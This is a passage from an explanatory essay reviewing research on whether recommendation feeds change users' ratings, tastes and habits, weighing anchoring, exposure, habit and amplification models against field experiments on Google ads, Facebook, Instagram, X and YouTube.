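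| Explanation | How fast the gain appears | After everyone gets the same feed | Judgment of people who never had the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better fit | At once, or as the system learns what each user likes | The gain disappears | They like the feed about as much as its users do |
| Selection | As unhappy people leave or stop answering | The gain lasts while those people are missing from the data | They like it less, on average, than the users who remain |
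| Preference shift | Gradually, with more exposure | People still choose and rate items differently, until their tastes drift back | They like it less than its users do |
| Report shift | As expectations or survey habits change | People give higher ratings to everything but make the same choices | They give it lower ratings but choose the same items from it |

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared two simulated recommenders. The first always followed users' initial interests, while the second planned ahead to collect as many clicks as possible over 20 rounds. The second got fewer clicks than the first for nine rounds and more from the tenth onward. Over the whole run, its click rate was 38.6%, against 36.3% for the first, but only 28% of its clicks went to items that users had favored at the start, against 67% for the first.

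That looks like a preference shift whose benefits took time to appear, and the simulated users' preferences did move further under the planner. But the measured shift was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner also favored high-quality items, which kept users from running out of time and leaving, so some of its late lead came from having more users remaining. Better fit can also produce a slow gain if the system needs weeks to learn about someone. YouTube's watch time fell and then rose after it demoted trashy videos. Changed tastes, returning users or better recommendations could each produce that pattern.

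Taking the feed away is more informative, but a question about satisfaction with the whole service could still miss a large change in tastes. If the company moves people from feed B to the even feed and asks how satisfied they are, they will say 0.50, the same as people who never had feed B. The change appears only when they rate particular kinds of video, because clips are now worth 0.6 to them and documentaries 0.4. Surveys about individual videos and choices between videos would be more likely to detect the change.

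Behavior can also change without any change in what people want. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) finds that people adapt what they click on to influence what they see later, and warns that clicks under different algorithms may not be comparable. Someone might skip a video they'd enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it. After removing the feed, the company would do better to offer people choices that they know won't affect future recommendations.

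The most direct test of a shift is to show the feed to people who never had it. If random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, the unexposed group's preferences are a good estimate of u₀. In the example, unexposed people would value feed A at 0.58, as its users do, and feed B at 0.42. The 0.16 difference is the shift. Selection can still distort the comparison if the company asks only the people who stayed, so it needs to follow up everyone it assigned, including those who quit.

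Unexposed people may also dislike a feed because they can't follow it. An update on a celebrity feud makes little sense to someone who missed the earlier ones, and a lesson on chess endgames is dull for someone who doesn't know the rules. A low rating could therefore reflect a lack of background more than a difference in taste. Researchers could give the unexposed group a short introduction first, but an introduction that supplied enough background would amount to exposing them.

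People who haven't been exposed to the recommender are also hard to find on a service that ranks everything. As a substitute, Carroll and colleagues use the preferences people would develop if a recommender chose items at random. They treat these as one possible "safe shift", a course of preference change that designers accept as a baseline. If the baseline is instead a person's original preferences, their measure of how far a policy has moved that person is the shift term xπ·(uπ − u₀), summed over time.

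All of this assumes that people already have definite preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences on the spot, and that making a choice changes later preferences most when the original ones were weak or uncertain. Someone who has never thought about documentaries may have no settled u₀ for a feed to change. Asking them about documentaries can also help create one, so a survey at the start of an experiment may change the preferences it is meant to record. A company can reduce this problem by giving both groups the same opening survey, and can measure the survey's effect by omitting it for a random part of each group.

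## How recommendations change ratings, tastes and habits

People tend to rate a film higher if a website predicts they'll like it. They often grow fonder of things they see repeatedly, get bored with things they see too often, and open an app today partly because they opened it yesterday. A recommender could cause any of these effects. Some would raise both engagement and reported satisfaction, but others would raise only one or lower both.

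### Ratings that follow the prediction

Report shift has the best experimental support. Sites that recommend films or products often display a predicted rating beside each item, such as four stars out of five. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues had participants rate films they had already seen, sometimes with a manipulated prediction on the screen. Participants tended to rate toward the prediction whether or not it was accurate, though they could detect systems that manipulated predictions. Changing the rating scale made little difference.

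In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), participants rated television programs immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved toward the predicted ratings they had been shown. Rating immediately reduced the role of memory, since someone who only half remembers a film might sensibly treat the prediction as a clue to how much they liked it. The effect was linear, so doubling the change in the prediction roughly doubled the change in the rating. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number people have just seen pulls their judgment toward it.

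The same team reviewed its work on films, television, songs and jokes in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022). On a five-star scale, raising the predicted rating shown to users by one star raised their average rating by about 0.35 stars.

Anchoring also affects what people will pay. In another set of experiments, participants had to sample digital songs before naming a price between 0 and 99 cents for each. Each extra star in the displayed prediction raised the price they offered by almost 20%, which is hard to explain as just a habit of filling in surveys. Participants may have taken the prediction as information about the song, or it may have put them in the mood to enjoy it, in which case the higher rating was partly sincere. Adomavicius and colleagues list both as possible mechanisms and note that researchers have mostly measured the effect right away,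 so there is little evidence on whether it lasts a day or a month.

### Polluted data

Adomavicius and colleagues use the term "preference pollution" for the effect of a recommendation on the rating that follows it. Companies use ratings to check their predictions and to train the next version of the system, and this anchoring distorts both uses.

Suppose someone would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system shows a prediction of 4. If the rating moves 0.35 stars toward the prediction for each star of difference, the person gives the film 3.35. The company then measures an error of 0.65 stars when the real error is 1, so it underestimates the system's error by about a third.

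Retraining could gradually fix the error. If the system displayed 3.35 to the next group of similar people, they would give about 3.12, and the group after that would give 3.04. Anchoring of this strength slows the correction but doesn't prevent it. A real system also learns from old ratings and other people's ratings, so its errors could last much longer. Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether such errors build up or correct themselves.

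Changing how a predicted rating is displayed reduces bias only a little. The team tested seven displays, and all of them biased the ratings people gave. Graphics caused less bias than numbers when people gave their ratings as numbers. Average ratings from other users biased people about as much as personal predictions did, and showing both together had about the same effect as showing one.

### Feeds that display no rating

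Feeds such as TikTok's don't usually show viewers a predicted rating for the next video. The closest experimental evidence comes from "top-N" lists, which recommend several items at once. Adomavicius and colleagues compared lists that they identified as recommendations with lists that they didn't, and displayed predicted ratings on only some of them. People's own ratings shifted as usual when predicted ratings were displayed, but the researchers found no discernible bias when they weren't, even if people knew that the system had picked the items for them.

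So anchoring on predictions is probably not a major reason for high satisfaction with feeds. Like and view counts might have a similar effect, since average ratings do, but like counts are a different kind of number and the list experiments didn't test them. Anchoring also probably doesn't explain the gains in Meta's test of its new Reels model. If both groups saw the same kind of display, anchoring could favor the new ranking only if that ranking showed people videos with higher counts.

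The list experiments measured how people rated items shortly after seeing a recommendation, so they don't rule out a slower change in taste from months of watching what the feed selects.

### Growing to like what the feed shows

Mere exposure is the tendency to like something more after encountering it more often. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 200 studies of the effect. Much of this research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read Japanese. In one experiment closer to a recommender, people saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each extra exposure to a proportion raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points.

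Curmei and colleagues turn this tendency into a rule for updating preferences. If u stands for the user's preferences and x for the item shown, then

new u = u + γ(x − u)

Each item moves the user's preferences a fraction γ (between 0 and 1) of the way toward itself, even if the user disliked that item.

Suppose the person whose preferences for documentaries and clips are (0.6, 0.4) sees only clips. With γ at 0.1, a value the researchers use in simulations, the preferences move to (0.54, 0.46) after one clip and about (0.39, 0.61) after four. Roughly the same shift made the feed of clips look like an improvement in the earlier example.

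A shift that large after four clips is unrealistic, and the γ of 0.1 isn't an estimate from real users. But even a γ of 0.001 would produce the same shift after about 420 clips, which someone who watches 600 a month would reach in about three weeks. An effect too small to notice after one clip could therefore matter a great deal if it adds up and doesn't fade.

### Surprise and getting used to things

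Conditioning is a change in behavior in response to good or bad consequences. In the version that Curmei and colleagues use, what matters is whether an item is better or worse than the user expected. They define surprise, s, as

s = arctan(current rating − weighted average of past ratings)

Recent ratings count more in the average. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the accompanying explanation works only this way round.) The user's preferences then change as follows:

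new u = u + γ|s|(x − u) if s is positive

new u = u + γ|s|(−x − u) if s is negative

Suppose a user rates a clip 0.5 after their earlier ratings averaged 0.3. The surprise is about 0.2, and with γ at 0.1, their preferences move 2% of the way toward the clip. If their average had been 0.7, the same clip would have disappointed them, and their preferences would have moved 2% of the way toward its opposite.

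Under this rule, users can tire of a successful recommendation. In the simulations, a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating finds something the user likes and keeps showing it. The user's interest grows, but so do their expectations. Once the item stops exceeding those expectations, a slightly worse experience can start a decline in which the user eventually loses all interest. Eventually their expectations fall far enough for another item to be a pleasant surprise, and the cycle starts again.

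Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles. Much of the research on conditioning used animals, and it measured behavior. A rat can learn to press a button for food without coming to like the button, so Curmei and colleagues had to assume that preferences change too.

The third effect in their paper is hedonic adaptation, in which people return to their usual level of happiness after a change. They model it as a steady drift back toward a baseline set of preferences, b, whatever the feed shows:

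new u = u + γ(b − u)

Experiments find that enjoyment fades quickly. People's happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in, and their happiness with paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These results show people tiring of a particular song or picture, rather than their taste for clips returning to what it was before they used the app, so they only weakly support the rule.

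The difference matters because adaptation limits how far exposure can move someone from their baseline. If exposure and adaptation are equally strong, a person who starts at a baseline of (0.6, 0.4) and sees only clips will settle at (0.3, 0.7). If exposure is ten times stronger, as in one of the paper's simulations, they will settle at about (0.05, 0.95). At that simulation's adaptation rate of 0.01, undoing half the change would take about 69 steps after the clips stop.

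Adaptation may also make a real improvement hard to detect. People could enjoy a better feed at first, get used to it, and then give the whole service the same survey rating as before, even though they'd be annoyed to lose the improvement.

### When small preferences grow

Under mere exposure, the feed can pull people toward anything it shows them. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) study the other pattern described earlier, in which existing likes and dislikes grow stronger, in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. In a summary of the work, Facebook (2021) described its central assumption as people being slightly inclined to reinforce their own opinions.

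The simulated recommender gives each item a score s = x·u, using its own estimate of the user's preferences for u. The logistic function σ turns the score into a predicted probability of a like, with a score of zero giving 50%. The user's actual probability is

σ(s) + γ·a·r(s), where r(s) = 2.33·s·e^(−s²)

Here γ is the user's sensitivity to influence. The factor a keeps the probability between 0 and 1, and equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones. The drift function r is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the others. It is largest for moderate scores, because people with firm opinions have less room to change them.

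With a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but a user with a sensitivity of 0.5 has a 79% chance of liking the item. The system learns from the extra likes and raises the score. The user's real preference then moves beyond the new score, so the next update raises the score again.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one equilibrium, where the user is indifferent to everything, and that it is unstable. The proof assumes that items vary along every feature in the model. If the user starts with any preference, the estimated preferences grow stronger overall with every update. If the features are also uncorrelated, every item with a nonzero score becomes more strongly liked or disliked, and none switches between the two.

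A recommender narrows the feed faster when it shows only its top choices, but amplification can also occur when it shows other items. More sensitive users also change faster. In simulations with users who were already inclined toward a rare type of item, the recommender showed them more and more of these items, even when they made up only 0.1% of the pool. The effect was smaller when the system learned more slowly.

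Much of the conclusion is built into the model's assumption that users' real preferences are stronger than the system's estimate at every step, in whichever direction the estimate points. The proof shows that such a tendency would accumulate, which isn't obvious, but it provides no evidence that people have it. Without that tendency, an accurate estimate would be stable. If people instead became a little less keen on whatever the system expected them to like, their preferences would weaken over time.

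The researchers also ran a three-week test on a Facebook video recommender. They chose people for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week, with 37,000 people in each group. For one group, they cut the ranking scores of such videos by 90%. That group saw fewer of the videos and interacted with content up to 2% more.

Kalimeris and colleagues take this as evidence that echo chambers can give users a bad experience. They may well be right, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recommendations amplify preferences. If months of exposure had given people a strong taste for borderline videos, removing most of them should have lowered engagement, at least at first. A simpler explanation is that the recommender had been showing people more of these videos than they wanted.

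Other evidence suggests that something limits amplification. Curmei and colleagues cite several audits of real recommenders that didn't find the strong extremism or polarization that theoretical models predict. Possible limits include adaptation, boredom and life outside the app.

### Searching for preference change in Amazon ratings

If recommenders reinforce people's tastes, those tastes may become harder to change. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for this effect in about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. His measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is meant to capture how much effort users need to signal that their preferences have changed.

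For each user and category, such as thrillers, Rystrøm adds up the user's ratings in a period, giving more weight to books that fit the category well. He calculates the user's normal range as anything within two standard deviations of their recent average. He counts a move from above that range to below it as a change of preference, and the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. The barrier is low for someone who goes from loving thrillers to rejecting them with few ratings along the way, and high for someone who gives many middling ratings first.

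The barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the 20 years, after adjustment for how many ratings each user made. That fits the idea that Amazon's recommender made tastes harder to change, but Rystrøm writes that the study doesn't provide a "smoking gun". The data don't include recommendations, browsing or purchases without ratings, and the study has no comparison group of similar readers without a recommender. Amazon's customers and catalog also changed enormously over the period.

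The sample is also a problem, because only about 51,000 of roughly 15 million users rated enough books and changed their preferences in the required way. The measure leaves out everyone whose taste stayed the same, including anyone the recommender had trapped completely. If a stronger recommender stopped the most easily influenced readers from changing at all, they would drop out of the data, and the average barrier among the rest could even fall.

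Rystrøm also cites a 2014 study of MovieLens, a noncommercial film recommender, in which users saw a slightly narrower range of films over time. The range narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations than for people who didn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if recommendations simply reinforced existing tastes.

### Enjoyment that rises and then falls

Exposure can also make people tire of things. Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, builds this into a model in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). Knight's summary, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, uses hip-hop as its main example. Many listeners needed time to appreciate the genre, so an algorithm that tested it on disco fans in 1978 might have dropped it after a few weeks of low engagement.

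In Knight's model, enjoyment of a style rises as people learn to appreciate it, peaks, and then falls as they hear too much of it. A platform can't easily tell from high engagement whether the music is good or merely familiar. Low engagement may mean that people haven't heard enough of the style yet, or that they have heard too much.

The platform can go wrong in two ways. It may understand how taste works but judge its choices over weeks, when a new taste takes years to develop. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and overlook the effect of its past recommendations. It can then reach what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps making the same choices.

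An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of hip-hop falls steadily from 8 out of 10 when it makes up 30% of what they hear to 4 when it makes up 80%. Their enjoyment of soft rock is always 4. A system that treats enjoyment as fixed plays more hip-hop as long as hip-hop scores higher than soft rock. It stops at 80%, where both score 4. All its predictions are now correct, and the listener's average enjoyment is 4. At 30% hip-hop, the average would be 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2, but the system never collects the data that would show this.

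Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that Knight supported the mathematical results with 1,000 simulation trials. A simulated system that treated familiarity as quality eventually stopped trying new things. Moderate prediction errors improved long-run enjoyment because they sometimes introduced unfamiliar styles and paused overplayed ones, but larger errors made it worse.

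Here the recommender changes how much people enjoy a style, in a way that lowers their satisfaction. If bored listeners leave, engagement falls too. If they stay because they have no better alternative, engagement holds steady while satisfaction drops, and the two can also move in opposite directions. An induced change in taste therefore doesn't have to raise both engagement and satisfaction, the pattern that makes a feed look successful. A two-week test might also measure people's growing enjoyment of something and end long before they tire of it.

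Knight's study had no human participants, and testing its claims properly would take years. As real-world support, Knight points out that 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film made more than $700 million worldwide. Boredom could explain this, but so could a run of worse films.

### Using an app more without enjoying it more

The strongest evidence of lasting change concerns habit. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define habit formation as an increase in tomorrow's demand caused by today's use. They distinguish it from a self-control problem, which leads people to use more today than they would have chosen in advance.

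In a 2020 experiment, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour of reduced use. If use were not habit-forming, it should have returned to its previous level as soon as the payments stopped.

| Period | Change in daily use compared with people not offered the money |
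|---|---|
| Three weeks with payment | −56 minutes (39%) |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

About a third of the reduction remained in the first three weeks without payment, and about a fifth in the next three. Participants predicted this pattern fairly accurately. Yet they cut down little in the weeks between hearing about the payment and receiving it. This early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for people who fully took their habits into account.

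The researchers also gave a separately randomized group a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits that restricted their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. In the researchers' model, eliminating self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than double the effect of the limits because, through habit, each extra hour of use today increases demand tomorrow.

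Habit can make people use an app more without making the app more enjoyable, by making the alternatives less enjoyable. Suppose an evening on the app is worth 6 to someone and an evening with a book is worth 7, so they read. After a few months of heavy use, the app is still worth 6, but they have become restless when they read, and the book is worth only 5. They now choose the app. Engagement has gone up and their rating of the app is still 6, but their evenings are worth 6 instead of 7.

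The results are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. People who took the payment cut their use by nearly an hour a day without a statistically significant change in happiness or life satisfaction, and they reported better concentration. The lost hour apparently wasn't adding much to their lives, though the experiment could have missed a small effect. The participants were volunteers during a pandemic. Because they cut back on whole apps and browsers, the experiment can't separate the effect of a recommender from those of friends, notifications or having a phone within reach.

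Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to these findings in a policy brief after a court held Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for deliberately designing addictive platforms (*K.G.M. v. Meta*). They still estimated that self-control problems and habit account for about a third of participants' social media use.

### Justifying time already spent

Habit by itself would raise engagement without changing satisfaction. Satisfaction could then rise if people persuaded themselves that the time was well spent. Watching clips for two hours a day while thinking they are worthless causes a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Deciding that the clips are quite good is an easier way to relieve it than stopping.

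Curmei and colleagues discuss a model of recommenders with a similar effect, in which users adopt more "convenient" preferences, meaning ones they expect to make their future engagement more valuable. The theory behind the model also covers sour grapes, the tendency to stop wanting what one can't have. A user with a feed full of clips might come to want clips and lose interest in the documentaries that never appear.

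Evidence from phone users suggests the opposite. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment used their phones heavily, and on average they would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool that limited their use. If they were justifying the time they spent, that didn't stop many of them from wanting to spend less. However, people who are content with their habits may have been less likely to volunteer, and someone can regret the total time they spend watching videos while still defending each one.

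Researchers could test for justification by comparing people who chose to watch a set of clips with people who had to watch the same clips for a study. Mere exposure should affect both groups, while justification should mainly affect those who chose, because the others can blame the researchers for the wasted time. The groups might already differ in taste, so the researchers would need to measure their interest in such clips beforehand.

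## What field experiments show about feeds changing their users

One way to test for a preference shift is to give two randomly chosen groups different systems for a few months, then give both the same system and see whether the groups still differ. Any remaining difference must come from the earlier months.

### What Google's ads taught people

Google's search-advertising team used this design to find out whether bad ads teach people to ignore ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call the final stage a post-period. They also compare the groups before the test, while both have the ordinary system, to check that they start out alike.

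Running an ordinary test for longer doesn't work nearly as well. Suppose people who see extra ads click 40% more than the comparison group in the first week and 37% more in the twelfth. The drop could mean that they started ignoring ads, or that advertisers changed what they were selling before Christmas. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for seasonal and advertiser changes with statistical models. In a post-period, both groups see the same kinds of ads in the same season, so neither the ads nor the season can explain a difference between them.

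This method gives no results until the treatment ends, which can take months. The team therefore added another group that gets the new system for only one day. Each day they pick new members for this group from a large pool of people who otherwise have the old system. They then compare how readily these people click on the new ads with how readily the original treatment group does, after weeks of seeing them. The difference shows how users are changing while the treatment is still running.

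The team applied this to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each case people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, roughly along an exponential curve, and the speed was about the same for all ten. A curve of this kind has the form

change after time t = L(1 − e^(−kt))

where L is the eventual change and k sets the speed. If half the change took four weeks (an invented figure), a test would detect 7% of it after three days, 29% after two weeks and 88% after twelve weeks.

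*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, attributes the size and direction of the change to the quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. Based on these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. A short test would have favored more ads, because people click more right away and lose trust only later.

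This is good evidence that a ranking system can change people's behavior in a way that outlasts the system, but weaker evidence that it changes their tastes. Someone who has clicked on ten useless ads has learned something true about the ads and may still want exactly the same things as before. The team also tracked browser cookies, which people can delete, though it ran several checks for bias from deletion. Reassuringly, ad quality predicted the changes in behavior, which it shouldn't do if the changes only reflected who kept their cookies.

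### When the recommender has learned too

A personalized feed's recommender learns from what each person does during the experiment. The two groups may therefore keep seeing different content after everyone is given the same system, even if the people themselves haven't changed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking score of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

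Late-night use went up by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% in a sample of 100,000 users from each group. People who never opened the app late at night showed no difference, as expected if the clips caused the increase. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content, so it had little data showing that they liked it. The reminders supplied that data, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. On this account, the lasting change was mainly in the recommender, whose suggestions now fit these users better.

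Only about 16% of the group saw a reminder because of the boost. If they produced the whole increase, their late-night use rose by about 90% of the comparison group's average, a somewhat surprising amount for one short clip. A single clip is unlikely to have given anyone a new taste, but several weeks of extra celebrity videos might have. Figures for time spent can't distinguish a taste the recommender discovered from one it then encouraged.

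If the two groups still use a feed differently in the post-period, the difference could come from the people, the recommender or both. To find out which, the company could erase what the recommender has learned about both groups, or show everyone the same fixed set of videos and ask for ratings.

### Turning ranking off

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known feed experiment, which moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds around the 2020 American election. Over three months, the time they spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

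The change of feed also showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Yet the researchers detected no change in political attitudes or polarization.

Small effects seem to be typical. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, although the published studies they cite for this figure cover about six weeks. In 2018, after keeping some users on its old feed for six months, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those users and users of the overhauled feed.

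An effect of 0.05 SD is about the size of the difference in ratings between ranked and chronological tweets in the Twitter audit. Researchers would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to detect it reliably. An average change of 1% across all users may also be a 10% change in a tenth of them and no change in the rest.

Narrower questions get clearer results. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of unfavorable comparisons with other people fell by 2%, while general well-being didn't change. Asking people whether they now enjoy celebrity clips might likewise reveal a change that a question about life or politics would miss. The chronological-feed experiments were designed to study an election, and their headline results don't include a question like this.

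### Turning ranking on

Nearly everyone in the Facebook and Instagram experiment had already used a ranked feed. If ranking changes people mostly in their first months with it, an experiment that removes it years later may detect very little of that change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test both turning ranking on and turning it off, because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed.

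In the summer of 2023, researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, and 4,965 people finished the study. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared the users assigned to switch feeds with those assigned to stay.

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
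|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 SD | −0.01 SD (not significant) |

Turning ranking on moved opinions to the right, including opinions about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but turning it off didn't move them back. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and more posts by activists than the chronological one, while posts from news organizations were 58% less common.

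The two effects do seem to differ in size, though perhaps by much less than the table suggests. The confidence interval for turning ranking on runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, while the results for people who started on the ranked feed make a shift back of more than about 0.03 SD unlikely. But only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, a third as many as started on the ranked feed, and effects detected in small samples tend to be overestimated.

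The accounts people followed are a plausible explanation. People who got the ranked feed discovered conservative activists there and followed them. They would still see those activists' posts after switching to a chronological feed, which consists of posts from the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues checked this with a browser extension that recorded what participants would have seen on each kind of feed. The chronological feeds of people who had been moved to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Turning ranking off produced no comparable change.

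This is close to Google's post-period. Both groups' posts came from the same simple rule, with no learned model to confound the comparison, and the feeds still differed because the people had made different choices. This is probably the best experimental evidence that a social media feed changes what its users later choose. However, only 599 people across the whole experiment were running the extension at the end, and a follow can last because nobody bothers to undo it. Someone may also have followed an activist whose views they already shared but whom they had never come across, which would be better fit rather than a change in what they wanted, at least when they followed.

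Follows alone also can't explain everything. The researchers measured the newly exposed group's opinions while those people were still on the ranked feed, so they didn't directly observe whether the new opinions lasted without it. They infer persistence from the people who left the ranked feed and whose opinions didn't change. The people who had originally chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X than that group. The result held after the researchers reweighted the sample to match these traits, but people who seek out a setting may differ in ways that a survey doesn't record.

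Self-reported life satisfaction didn't change significantly in either direction, although turning ranking on raised engagement. But life satisfaction is a much broader measure than satisfaction with X.

### Slanted recommendations and bots on YouTube

People often ask whether video recommendations pull viewers toward more extreme material. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos. Participants watched up to five videos in one session. After each video, some saw two recommendations from each political side, while others saw three from one side and one from the other.

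The slanted recommendations had limited effects on political opinions. This is evidence against the idea that one evening down a "rabbit hole" turns people into extremists, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a year of such evenings. If opinions approached a new level at the speed in the invented example above, less than 3% of the eventual change would happen during a single session, even one that lasted all day.

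Another approach measures how much of what people watch is due to the recommender, rather than how their opinions change. In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had bots replay the viewing histories of real users, so that YouTube would treat the bots as it treated those users. Some bots then kept watching what the real user had watched, while others picked videos from the recommendations by a fixed rule.

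On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content. Those users evidently chose partisan videos more often than the recommender suggested such videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations adjusted after about 30 videos, and the homepage adjusted more slowly.

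This makes it less likely that YouTube's recommender was steadily moving people toward the extremes during the study. But bots have no tastes to change, so the comparison can only measure what the recommender adds to a viewer's existing preferences. If recommendations had helped give someone a taste for partisan videos years earlier, that taste would show up in the comparison as the person's own choice.

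### Leaving Facebook for a month

Deactivation experiments remove the whole service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

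In the weeks after the payment ended, both groups could use the same Facebook again, but people who had taken the break used it about a fifth less than the comparison group. Before the experiment, the typical participant wanted around $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, those who had taken the break would accept less money for another one than the comparison group would.

We would expect this if using Facebook makes people want it and a month away weakens that desire. The lower price could also come from learning. Someone who expected to be miserable without the app, and then wasn't, would ask for less money to give it up again, even if their tastes hadn't changed. Either way, the price users put on the service depended partly on whether they had recently been using it, which is a problem for anyone who treats that price as a measure of what the service is worth to them.

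The later studies are larger and find smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports that leaving Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election, rather than for one week, improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 SD. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 SD.

Deactivation also seems to affect politics more than a change of feed does. Gauthier and colleagues note that the 2018 break reduced political polarization. A break in 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump, though that result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who only lose the ranking still see the accounts it led them to, whereas people who leave don't. That fits the evidence on follows, but leaving also takes away friends, groups, notifications and an hour of screen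 time, so we can't attribute the difference to the feed.

### A rise in use with no comparison group

Recent figures from X show why these experiments are worth running. The Polish technology site Spider's Web reported in December that time spent on X in the United States had risen by nearly 40%, while Instagram, YouTube and TikTok stayed about level and Reddit fell by around 10% (*Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej*, 2026). The figures come from an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helped finance Elon Musk's purchase of X.

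The rise began around July, but the number of daily users didn't grow until November, when it went up by about 8%. For most of the period, the same number of people were apparently spending more time on X. The cause could be a better feed, a stronger habit, a new taste for what X recommends, or the news. The analyst, Moses Sternstein, considered the football World Cup, international tensions and the American elections, and found that none of them alone explained the pattern. He also didn't rule out a fault in the data. Without a comparison group or a satisfaction survey, the figures are consistent with almost any explanation.

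Spider's Web also describes a study of 715 American X users from autumn 2024. The accounts people chose to follow mostly posted things in line with their stated values, while the ranking more often promoted posts that clashed with those values. If the feed had thoroughly changed its users' values to fit what it promoted, we would expect a closer match. People tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values, so the mismatch may have increased engagement.

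### Are the effects too small and too slow?

These results support a fairly strong objection to the shift explanation. Companies usually test a ranking change for one or two weeks before launching it, and gains in engagement and ratings often show up within that time. The experiments on attitudes find effects of at most about 0.1 SD after seven weeks, and usually less than half that. Google's users needed months to finish adjusting to different ads. A process that slow can't do much in the first three days of a test, so an improvement that appears by then must come almost entirely from better fit.

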